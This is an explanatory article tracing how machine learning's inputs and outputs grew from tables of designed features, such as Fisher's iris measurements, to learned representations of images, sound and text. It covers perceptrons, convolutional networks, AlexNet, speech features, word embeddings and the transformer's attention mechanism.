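# How the inputs and outputs of machine learning have broadened

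## What are the inputs and outputs of a learning system?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. What such a program takes in is its input, and what it returns is its output. For much of the field's history, the input was a short list of measurements and the output was a category or a number. For example, a program might take four lengths measured from a flower and return the name of its species. Current systems take in text, photographs, sound, video, tables and scientific measurements, and produce text, pictures, speech and actions. Readers need some vocabulary to follow this change, partly because researchers use words like "feature" and "modality" in more than one way, and a phrase like "computers can handle images" can mean several things.

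### A function fitted to examples

In his 2012 textbook *Machine Learning*, Murphy treats learning as estimating a function. An unknown function f maps each input x in a set X of possible inputs to an output y = f(x) in a set Y of possible outputs. The training set consists of N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), each containing an input and its correct output. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to build an estimate of f, which then supplies outputs for new inputs. A program could get the training pairs right simply by looking them up. The hard part is generalization, which means giving the right outputs for inputs outside the training set.

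The builders of a learning system must choose the inputs X and outputs Y before training starts. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a deep learning textbook, uses the example of a phone that wakes up when its owner says "Alexa". Here X contains snippets of audio, at roughly 44,000 numbers a second, and Y contains only "yes" and "no". A flexible program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, maps each input to an output. Training changes the parameters until the outputs mostly agree with the examples, and the program with its parameters fixed is called the model. Making the phone respond to "Apricot" instead probably requires only different parameter values. Turning photographs into captions may require a different family of programs, which is why more data alone was not enough to make new kinds of input and output possible.

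The task is classification when Y is a list of categories and regression when Y is a quantity such as a price. Murphy notes that outputs can in principle be anything, but that most methods assume one of these two types. The examples don't always need a human labeller. For instance, a sentence with one word hidden can serve as x, and the hidden word as y.

### Features, raw data and learned representations

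A feature is one measurable property of an example, given to the system as a number or a category. The statistician Ronald Fisher's 1936 table of irises has four features for each flower: the length and width of its sepals and petals. UCI's *Iris*, the version in a widely used archive of datasets, has 150 flowers, fifty from each of three species. Tabular data is data like this, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, where the columns are fixed in advance. In a table of homes, a small flat in New York might be the row [600, 1, 1, 60], for square feet, bedrooms, bathrooms and minutes' walk to the centre.

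As Murphy points out, a botanist had done a good deal of the work on the irises before any algorithm ran. Someone chose which four lengths to measure, and the table leaves out everything else about the flowers, such as their colour, veins and smell. The table can also contain mistakes. Two rows of the UCI version differ from Fisher's article, and a program that has only the table cannot check them against the flowers.

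A designed feature is one that a computer calculates by a rule a person wrote. For a scanned letter of the alphabet, the rule might count the black pixels in each row and column, or the enclosed holes. For an email, it might take a fixed list of words and record a 1 for each word that occurs in the message and a 0 for each that does not. This turns messages of any length into equally long rows of numbers, which older methods needed, but it loses the order of the words.

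Raw data is data close to what a device or a writer recorded, such as pixels, sound samples or characters. Textbooks often call these features too, as *Introduction* does for the pixel values of a photograph, so a system that "learns from features" may be using raw data or features that a person designed. Some data is also rawer than other data, since someone has usually cropped the photograph or resampled the sound before training begins.

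A model that starts from raw data has to find useful properties itself. A trained model's learned representation is the set of internal numbers it uses to describe its input. An encoder is the part of a system that turns data into such a representation, and a decoder is the part that turns it back into data.

Whisper, a speech recognition system from OpenAI, has both. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) sets out its working in two lines:

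h = E(A)

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

The encoder E takes a grid of sound frequencies, A, and produces the representation h. Nobody chose what the individual numbers in h stand for. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is one unit in the sequence a model processes, typically a word or a piece of one in Whisper's transcripts. In models that turn pictures into sequences, it can be a patch of an image. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens it has already produced, h and a few prompt tokens, c.

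### Modality, format, task and encoding

A modality is a type of data with its own structure, such as text, images, sound, video or tables. An image's structure includes the arrangement of its pixels, so a person can no longer read a handwritten digit after its pixels are reordered. The order of the columns in the iris table matters much less, and changing it in the same way for every row loses nothing of value. Murphy shows that many general-purpose classifiers do exactly as well on scrambled digits as on the originals, provided every image is scrambled the same way, because they never used the layout. Structure is therefore a property of the data, whether or not a method uses it.

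It is harder to say where one modality ends and another begins. In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) criticized the two main kinds of definition. Definitions based on the human senses group printed text with photographs, since people see both, and leave out signals that people cannot sense. Definitions based on how a computer encodes information treat the same picture saved as a PNG and as a JPEG as two modalities. They proposed a definition that depends on the task, in which two inputs belong to different modalities if they reach the learning system in different representations, or if no one-to-one mapping connects their basic units of information. For example, transcribed speech counts as text when the task needs only the words, but the speech and its transcript are two modalities when the task depends on hesitation or tone of voice.

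That definition is careful but awkward for a history, because a single model would gain and lose modalities as its users changed tasks. The plain list of data types is easier to assign dates to. It is still worth keeping the proposal's rule that only the data that reaches the learning system, after any pre-processing, counts. If a phone app transcribes a spoken question and passes the words to a language model, the model's input is text, even though the app's input was speech.

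A file's format does not reliably indicate its modality. A PDF may contain typed characters or a scanned picture of a page, and the two can look identical on screen, but a model receives characters in one case and pixels in the other. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) converted the pages of scientific papers from PDF to image files and compared how models answered questions about a paper from the images and from the text.

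The task is also separate from the input modality. A system can caption or classify the same photograph. From audio alone, Whisper can transcribe a recording, translate it into English, identify the language or detect whether anyone is speaking, and Radford and colleagues used a few special tokens to specify the task for the decoder. Tasks that share an input may still need different information from it. Murphy observes that a program that finds faces in a photograph should ignore differences in hairstyle, while a program that identifies the people may depend on them.

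Encoding, the choice of numbers that represent the data, causes the most confusion with sound. A model can take in samples, which are measurements of the sound wave at thousands of evenly spaced moments a second, or a spectrogram, which is a grid with time along one side, frequency along the other and the strength of the sound in each cell. The modality is sound in both cases. According to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026), much of the spectrogram's early appeal was that audio researchers could borrow convolutional networks developed for pictures. In *From Objectives to Applications*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) review both audio models that use samples and those that use spectrograms.

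The same choice comes up for outputs. A system that generates a spectrogram needs a separate program, a vocoder, to turn it into a playable wave. Generating the wave directly avoids that step but produces very long sequences, and *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) found no system in its survey that generated waves directly.

Some cases are borderline. *Seeing isn't Hearing* (2025) tests vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on images of spectrograms of spoken words. The information began as sound, but the model receives it as a picture, so a good score would be evidence of its ability to interpret images.

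A multimodal model handles more than one modality across its inputs and outputs. Whisper fits this definition because it takes in sound and produces text, though people mostly use the term for broader systems. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a function from a set of input modalities to a set of output modalities. The two sets often differ. Kimi K2.5, for instance, takes in text, images and video but returns only text. An, Lu and colleagues call a model "native" only if it integrates the modalities in the main network, rather than joining a separate encoder onto a finished language model.

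### How large the inputs and outputs are

Counting the numbers in one input gives a rough idea of the distance between a table and raw data.

| One input | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| An iris flower | 4 lengths | 4 |
| A handwritten digit in shades of grey | 28 × 28 pixels | 784 |
| A second of speech as Whisper's spectrogram | 100 time steps × 80 frequency bands | 8,000 |
| A second of speech at 16 kHz | 16,000 samples | 16,000 |
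| A colour image | 224 × 224 pixels × 3 colours | 150,528 |

The image size is common in research. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes shrinking each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cropping a 224 by 224 square, with 8 bits for each of the three colours at every pixel. The spectrogram row follows Whisper's design, which takes a reading in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Switching from samples to a spectrogram halves the count, so the size of an input depends on its encoding even within a single modality.

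The image has 37,632 times as many numbers as the flower, but not that much more useful information, because neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other, while the botanist picked four lengths that differ between species. If the four lengths are all under 10 centimetres and the botanist rounds to the millimetre, they can form at most 100 million combinations, whereas the number of possible images is 256 to the power of 150,528, which has more than 360,000 digits. No collection of examples could cover a noticeable share of these images, so a model that works on new photographs has to rely on regularities in how photographs look.

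The natural unit for outputs is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among K options contains at most log₂ K bits.

| One output | Calculation | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | log₂ 2 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 classes | log₂ 1,000 | about 10 |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100 × log₂ 100,000 | about 1,660 |
| A 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 × 8 | 1,204,224 |

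These bit counts are upper bounds, reached only if every possible output is equally likely. English is far more predictable, so a real passage of 100 tokens carries fewer than 1,660 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard an output is to produce. Judging whether a scan shows cancer takes years of medical training, even though the answer is only one bit, while any computer can generate a picture of random noise that uses all 1.2 million bits.

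The number of bits in a system's inputs and outputs matters for training as well as for use. Murphy quotes a 1996 argument by the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The brain's visual system has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning to see would take about 10⁵ bits a second. A parent who says "that's a dog" supplies a few bits at best, so nearly all the information has to come from the input itself. The estimate is crude, since it assumes that each connection needs about one bit. But it explains the appeal of training a system to predict missing parts of its own input, where every hidden word or image patch provides an answer to learn from.

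### What "handles images" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different achievements. It may mean that a system performs a task on images using features that people designed, like a program that reads postcodes by counting strokes and holes. It may mean that a system learns from the pixels, and training determines which properties matter. Or it may mean that a general model, which people also use for writing, coding and much else, works with images competently.

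A model accepts a modality if it can take it in or produce it. It is competent in that modality if it does so about as reliably as a capable person. An and colleagues give a table of more than forty recent models. The ticks in it show which of text, images, audio and video each model accepts, whether or not it is competent in them.

Sun and colleagues showed how much a model's performance can depend on the form of its input by giving seven models identical questions as text and as a picture of that text. On school maths problems, an open model named Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94% correctly from the text and 31% from the picture, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 96% both ways. Qwen3-VL-8B could read the pictures, since it scored 95% when the researchers had it first copy out the text and then solve the problem from its own copy. Across the models, pictures lowered scores mainly because most models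 responded to them with much shorter answers that skipped the working. On pages from real scientific papers, nearly all the models did better with the picture, so even a single model's competence with pictures of text depends on the task.

Besides reading text in images, models must recognise the objects in them. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with photographs of the things they named. All the models it tested lost accuracy, by 13.5 percentage points with one photograph and around 20 with more. Accuracy fell much less when pictures of the written words were used instead, which suggests that the models had trouble recognising the objects.

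The date of any step therefore depends on which meaning is used. In 2012 Murphy reported that most new digital cameras had built-in face detectors, and in the same chapter that most machine learning methods still used features chosen by a person. Images became an input before 2012 if those cameras count, but if the test is whether a general model is competent with any picture a user supplies, Qwen3-VL-8B still did not pass it in the 2026 results.

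## Did machine learning begin with tables?

By 1960 a machine was learning from a camera, and in the late 1980s researchers trained networks directly on pixels and letters. These examples contradict the common account that machine learning started with tables of measurements and later moved on to images, sound and text. Several famous early examples do fit that order, and the account remains plausible partly because most practical systems before about 2010 turned images, sound and text into tables before any learning took place.

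### The case for tables

The oldest of the usual examples is the iris table. The botanist Edgar Anderson collected the data, as Andrews and Herzberg (1985) note, and Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, used them to demonstrate a way of telling species apart. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of the four lengths that would put two species as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each species. For *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor*, with lengths in centimetres, the result was:

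X = sepal length + 5.90 × sepal width − 7.13 × petal length − 10.10 × petal width

An average setosa scores about 12.3 and an average versicolor about −21.5. These averages are roughly ten standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them sorts all hundred flowers correctly. Fisher was doing statistics, though, and used no computer.

A better example of a machine that learned is the checkers program described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). The program ran on an IBM 704 and learned to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. It looked several moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring one property of the position. Samuel supplied 38 terms besides the count of pieces, and the program used 16 of them at a time.

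The program learned by adjusting the weights. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the terms in the position's favour gained weight. When a term repeatedly showed the weakest correlation with these corrections, the program moved it to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with another. After a series of 28 games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". A later version was much stronger, but Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reports that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

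The computer stored the whole board, normally with four bits for each of the 32 playing squares, but this learning procedure used only a row of designed features. Samuel had tried to score positions without the usual checkers concepts, but every attempt failed, and he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms. A second procedure stored complete boards with their scores, but this mainly saved the program from working out the same positions again.

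Decision trees, which became popular in the 1980s, depend even more on good columns because each step usually tests only one feature. On the iris data, testing whether the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm identifies all fifty setosas, and testing whether it is narrower than 1.75 cm mostly separates the other two species. Together, the two tests classify 144 of the 150 flowers correctly. Testing one pixel of a photograph would rarely be as useful, since the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

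Students and researchers practised on such data because it was easy to get. In 1987 David Aha and other graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, started the UCI repository, an archive of mostly tabular datasets. The iris table was added in July 1988, according to its description file, *Iris Plants Database*, which lists the publications that had already used it as "too many to mention". Some of the archive's tables began as other types of data. Its letter recognition dataset describes each of 20,000 printed letters by 16 designed features, and its spam dataset reduces each email to 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies.

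### Learning from sensors and letters

Four systems from before 1990 learned from inputs much closer to raw data. All were neural networks, which are made of layers of connected simple units. Training adjusts the strength of some or all of the connections.

| System | Took in | Returned | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron, shapes (1960) | 400 light sensors, each on or off | 8 responses, each 0 or 1 | Found every X among other letters, with 59% false alarms |
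| NETtalk, pronunciation (1987) | 7 characters of text | A speech sound and its stress | 78% of sounds correct |
| ALVINN, driving (1988) | 960 camera pixels and 256 distance readings | One of 45 steering directions | Drove 400 metres along a path |
| Digit reader (1989) | 256 pixels | One of 10 digits | 96.6% correct |

In the summer of 1958, the year people often give for the Mark I, the machine existed only as a simulation on an IBM 704. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, wrote that the world would soon witness its birth (Rosenblatt, 1958). His team tested the hardware in the second half of 1959, and SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* gives 23 June 1960 as the date of a press demonstration.

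The Mark I Perceptron's sensors sat in a 20 by 20 grid inside a camera, where the film would normally go. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explains that effectively random wiring linked the sensors to 512 association units. Each unit switched on if its combined input passed a threshold, and the active units sent voltages to the response units. Learning happened only in this last stage. A small motor set each association unit's voltage between −11 and +11 volts. When a response was wrong, the operator turned a switch and the motors adjusted the active units' voltages until the response changed. The 512 units were therefore features of a kind, but nobody had designed them and training did not alter them.

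Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, tested the perceptron on tasks related to reading aerial photographs. After training on the letter X, it found all ten Xs but also responded to every E and every O. It did better with simple shapes. When it combined its responses to each picture in four positions, false alarms fell from 27% to 3%, though the test used only thirty pictures. It also recognised an aircraft inside a protective wall in 11 of 12 tests. But those aircraft were silhouettes traced from photographs and filled in by hand, because the sensors could not register shades of grey and reduced a real photograph to a jumble of black spots.

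The three later systems trained all their layers with back-propagation, which works backwards from the output error to find how each connection should change. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) moved a window along a text and trained a network, NETtalk, to give the sound of the middle character. For the "c" in "a cat", the window contains the phrase and the spaces around it, and the correct output is a "k" sound. The surrounding letters matter because "c" sounds different in "city".

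Early in training, NETtalk's speech sounded like babbling because the network distinguished vowels from consonants but gave every vowel the same sound. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. The 78% in the table is its score on the next 439 words from the same child. Its inputs were plain letters, but its outputs were designed features, 21 of which described how the mouth makes a sound. A commercial synthesiser turned the output into audio.

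Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a system that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads because real ones were difficult to collect in enough different conditions. In sunny autumn weather, it followed a path through woodland at half a metre a second. The university's conventional image-processing program drove the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, using a faster computer. But that program had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN's training took half an hour once the generator of artificial roads existed. ALVINN was also an early multimodal system, using laser distance readings as well as pictures. The distance readings contributed little on this course, since the driving got no worse when Pomerleau replaced them with a constant picture of a clear road.

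*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network "directly fed with images, rather than feature vectors". The network applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, an operation called convolution. The digits came from postcodes on real American mail. Contractors had already found each postcode and cut it into digits, and bad cuts caused about half of the network's errors. The network made no mistakes on the 700 printed digits in the test, and its error rate on the handwritten digits was about 4.6%. To bring that down to 1%, the system had to reject about 9% of the handwritten digits. This estimate is slightly generous because Le Cun and colleagues used the test results to set the rejection thresholds.

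All four inputs were small. The largest, ALVINN's, had 1,217 numbers, less than 1% of the 150,528 in a colour image of the size common in later research. People had also simplified the inputs by tracing silhouettes, separating digits or, in ALVINN's case, keeping only the blue part of the camera image because it showed the road most clearly. These systems are good evidence that learning from near-raw data was possible, but weaker evidence that it would work on an ordinary photograph.

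### How images, sound and text became tables

Before about 2010, most systems for ordinary photographs, recordings and documents relied on features designed by people. One well-known example, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), describes an image by the directions of its edges. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published it in 2005 for finding pedestrians.

HOG works on a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels high. At each pixel, the program takes the difference in brightness between the neighbours to the left and right, and between those above and below. If these differences are 40 and 30, the change in brightness has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a direction of about 37 degrees. The program then divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram of directions for each cell, with nine ranges of 20 degrees each. In the simplest version, the pixel in this example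 adds 50 to the range from 20 to 40 degrees.

Finally, the program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and rescales the numbers in each block to reduce the effect of changes in lighting. With 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, every window becomes a row of 3,780 numbers. A standard classifier can learn from a table of these rows, labelled "person" or "no person". Training sets how much each column counts, but it cannot change the size of the cells or the number of directions. The histograms discard most of the colour and blur the exact position of each edge. The blurring helps in detecting pedestrians, because people's outlines differ. SIFT, an earlier method by David Lowe, makes similar histograms around distinctive points in an image, with 128 numbers for each point.

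For speech, the usual features were mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A program cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and calculates the strength of each frequency in a slice. It then groups the frequencies into bands using the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch. A common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is:

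m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The range from 0 to 1,000 hertz covers 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only about 138. Bands of equal width in mels therefore give much more detail at low frequencies, where people hear differences better. With 26 bands, a slice becomes 26 numbers, and the program takes the logarithm of each.

The last step describes these 26 numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and keeps the amounts of only the slowest 13 or so. The slow waves capture the broad shape of the sound, which depends on the positions of the tongue and lips, and the fast ones mostly reflect the pitch of the voice. A second of speech shrinks from 16,000 samples to about 1,300 numbers. Losing pitch matters little for recognising English words, but pitch can distinguish one Mandarin word from another, so engineers often added it back as a separate feature. Whisper's spectrogram comes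 from much the same steps except the last, so even a system that learns its own representation can start from a designed encoding.

The result is a table with a row for every 10 milliseconds, but it is awkward to work with because recordings have different lengths and the order of the rows matters. Speech systems therefore needed another method to handle time, usually a hidden Markov model, which estimates the sequence of sounds most likely to have produced the rows.

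Text was simpler to convert. A program gave each word in a fixed vocabulary its own column and counted how often the word occurred. Here are the rows for two short sentences:

| Sentence | landlord | sued | tenant | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant sued the landlord | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The landlord sued the tenant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rows are identical, so any fixed function of the row must return the same output for both sentences. A program asked who brought the case can therefore get at most one of the two sentences right, however many examples it trains on. The five words have 5!/2! = 60 distinct orders, because "the" occurs twice, and all 60 give this row.

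For many tasks, losing the word order was tolerable. A program that sorts articles into law and sport can use "sued" and "tenant" in either order. Programmers could recover some of the order by counting pairs of neighbouring words, since only the first sentence contains "tenant sued". But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, most of which never appear in the training documents, and counting pairs still misses connections between words further apart.

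### What the common account gets right and wrong

The account fairly describes most practical work before about 2010. Once people had designed the features, the same kind of classifier could find pedestrians, filter spam or assess loans, because in each case it received rows of equal length. Much of the skill was in choosing the features, and each new type of data needed new ones before a system could learn from it.

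The account is wrong about what came first. Samuel's checkers program and the first perceptrons date from the same few years, and the iris table reached the UCI repository the same year Pomerleau presented ALVINN. Samuel distinguished the two approaches in his 1959 paper. One was to let a randomly connected network learn through reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other was to design a program to learn particular things, which meant reprogramming it for every new task. He chose the second because it was feasible on the computers of the time, whereas the networks anyone could build were tiny compared with an animal's brain.

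His reasoning explains the long reliance on tables better than a sequence of stages does. Designed features made large inputs small enough to learn from with the computers and datasets available, and learning from pixels worked mainly where the images were already small. But in 2012, a network trained on the pixels of ordinary photographs beat systems with designed features in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects.

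## How did systems come to learn from raw images, sound and text?

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition worked on the same principle as the digit reader of 1989, but it was far larger and learned from far more pictures. Within about two years, most competitors in image recognition had given up hand-designed features. Speech recognition was changing at about the same time, and text soon followed. By 2020 one design, the transformer, could learn from both text and images with few changes. People attribute this shift to more data, faster computers or better designs, and a few experiments changed only one of these factors at a time.

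### Convolution, step by step

A convolutional network searches a picture for small patterns using filters, which are small grids of numbers. Here is a picture of 16 pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a filter of four numbers and the result of applying it:

```
Picture      Filter     Result

0 0 9 9      -1  1      0 18 0
0 0 9 9      -1  1      0 18 0
0 0 9 9                 0 18 0
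0 0 9 9
```

The program lays the filter over the four pixels in the top left corner, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it and adds the products. All four pixels are 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18. Another step to the right, it is −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 = 0. The sum is large only where dark meets bright, so this filter detects vertical edges. A person fixed a similar rule in HOG, but a convolutional network learns the numbers in its filters during training.

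The program uses the same four numbers at every position, which is called weight sharing. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 18s move with it, and the network does not have to relearn the pattern at each position. Sharing also greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer of the 2012 network has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels × 3 colours, or 34,848 weights, and it outputs 290,400 numbers. Connecting each output number separately to all 150,528 numbers in the image would take about 43.7 billion weights.

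Next, the network replaces every negative result with zero. An edge from bright to dark would give −18 with this filter, which becomes 0, so the network needs a different filter to detect that edge. Some layers also do pooling, which keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.

The second layer applies its own filters to the results of the first. One might respond to a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. Each number in a later layer also depends on more of the picture. With 2 × 2 filters, a number in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels and one in the third on 4 × 4. Without the step that removes negative numbers, or something like it, any stack of filters would be equivalent to one larger filter.

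### AlexNet and the end of designed features for images

The competition gave every team the same 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test photograph, and its top-five error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers allowed five because each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several objects. With only one guess, a program that correctly named an apple could be marked wrong because the official label was for the strawberry beside it.

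Systems with designed features won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, with error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 the winner had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning system, now called AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. That result came from combining seven networks, two of which were also trained on a larger set of photographs from outside the competition.

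| Entry or variant, 2012 | Photographs used | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, designed features | 1.2 million | 26.2% |
| One network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks | 1.2 million, plus 15 million for two of them | 15.3% |

The fairest comparison is between error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, because the runner-up also averaged several classifiers. That difference is still much larger than the improvement from hand-designed features over the previous two years.

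The standard version of the network had 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. Its input was the pixel values of a cropped photograph, minus their average over the training set. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, which were made for video games and can do many simple calculations at once. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across the two.

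With 60 million parameters, the network could memorise the training photographs. The 1.2 million labels, at about 10 bits each, supplied only about 12 million bits to constrain them. To reduce this risk, the network was trained on random crops and mirror images, which gave 2,048 versions of each photograph. A method called dropout also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

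After training, many of the first layer's filters detected edges at various angles, and others detected blobs of colour. The edges were similar to those in HOG, although no one had specified them. Later layers combined the edges and colours into patterns that no one had specified either.

Many researchers had not expected learned features to replace designed ones. According to the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In 2013 the vast majority of ImageNet entries used deep convolutional networks. Designed features lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program must also find each object's position. That year's detection winner still used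 designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and to 3.57% in 2015 with ResNet, a much deeper network with connections that skip layers. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person gets about 5% wrong, and the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the best error was 2.25%. Researchers now mostly test general models on answering questions about pictures, which is a much broader skill than choosing among 1,000 labels.

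### Speech recognition keeps some of its designed features

In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced one part of a larger system. The hidden Markov models of the time required a score for how well each short slice of audio matched each possible speech sound. A Gaussian mixture model computed this score by representing each speech sound as a blend of bell-shaped clusters of feature values. A neural network could instead take several slices at once and output a probability for each speech sound.

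*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared view of four research groups that deep networks beat mixture systems on a variety of tests, "sometimes by a large margin". Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported one of the larger margins in 2011. They trained both kinds of system on the same 309 hours of telephone conversations, and the deep network got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the mixture system. A mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of training data, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6% on the same test.

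These networks still took in designed features, usually the mel-frequency coefficients that earlier systems used. Engineers soon found that networks did well with the strengths of the frequency bands alone, so they dropped the last step in computing the coefficients. In 2015 Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a network on the waveform itself. Trained on over 2,000 hours of speech, it matched a similar network that took in mel-frequency bands. Giving a network both inputs cut the number of errors by about 3%.

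Sound therefore followed a different course from images. Systems could learn from the raw waveform, but this gained little because the designed encoding already kept nearly everything speech recognition needs. Whisper, released seven years later, still starts from a spectrogram.

### Words as vectors

Text presented a different problem. Characters are already compact and exact, but a word's spelling reveals little about its meaning. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers made up for this. To work out who ate what in "John ate the apple", the best systems first ran another program to draw a tree of the sentence's grammar, then computed features such as the path through the tree from a word to the verb, or whether the sentence was active or passive. One system added 25 variants of 12 new kinds of feature to an already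 long list. The best systems used more features for harder tasks.

Collobert and colleagues replaced nearly all of this with a lookup table. The table gives each word in the dictionary its own vector, a column of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. Vectors learned this way are called word embeddings. Part of the training used about 852 million words of unlabeled text. The title includes "almost" because the system still relied on some existing knowledge about language, though less than earlier systems did. A program also converted the words to lower case first and recorded capital letters as a separate feature, so the input was not entirely raw.

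Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) found two simpler ways to train the vectors in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. In one, the program predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. In the other, called skip-gram, it uses one word to predict its neighbours. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. In the older word counts, "landlord" was as different from "tenant" as from "banana", because each word had its own column.

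The vectors also captured some relationships between words. Taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gives a point closest to "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closest to "Paris". These examples make the vectors look slightly better than they are, because Mikolov and colleagues' test excludes the words in the question when it searches for the nearest one. On thousands of such questions, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, counting only exact matches as correct.

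The main weakness of these vectors is that each word has the same vector in every sentence. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share a single list of numbers. Averaging the neighbours also discards their order, as the older word counts did.

### Attention and the transformer

The solution came from machine translation. Around 2014, translation networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. This summary was a vector of the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The decoder, the part of the network that generated output, produced the translation from this vector alone, and quality fell sharply as sentences got longer.

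Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector hⱼ for each of the T words in the original sentence. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder calculates a mixture of them:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢ_T h_T

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. A small network scores each original word for its relevance to the next word of the translation, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This method is called attention, and the scoring network is trained together with the rest of the model. Attention helps with phrases like "the man", which in French is "l'homme". The decoder needs information about both "the" and "man" to choose "l'" over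 "le" or "la", and the weights covered both words.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and built a network, the transformer, around attention. In a transformer, words attend to other words in the same sentence. The network multiplies each word's vector by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, they give:

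Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. A large result means one word is relevant to another. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and each word's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. The original transformer did this eight times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices each time. It had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. After the first layer, "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and sentences about loans.

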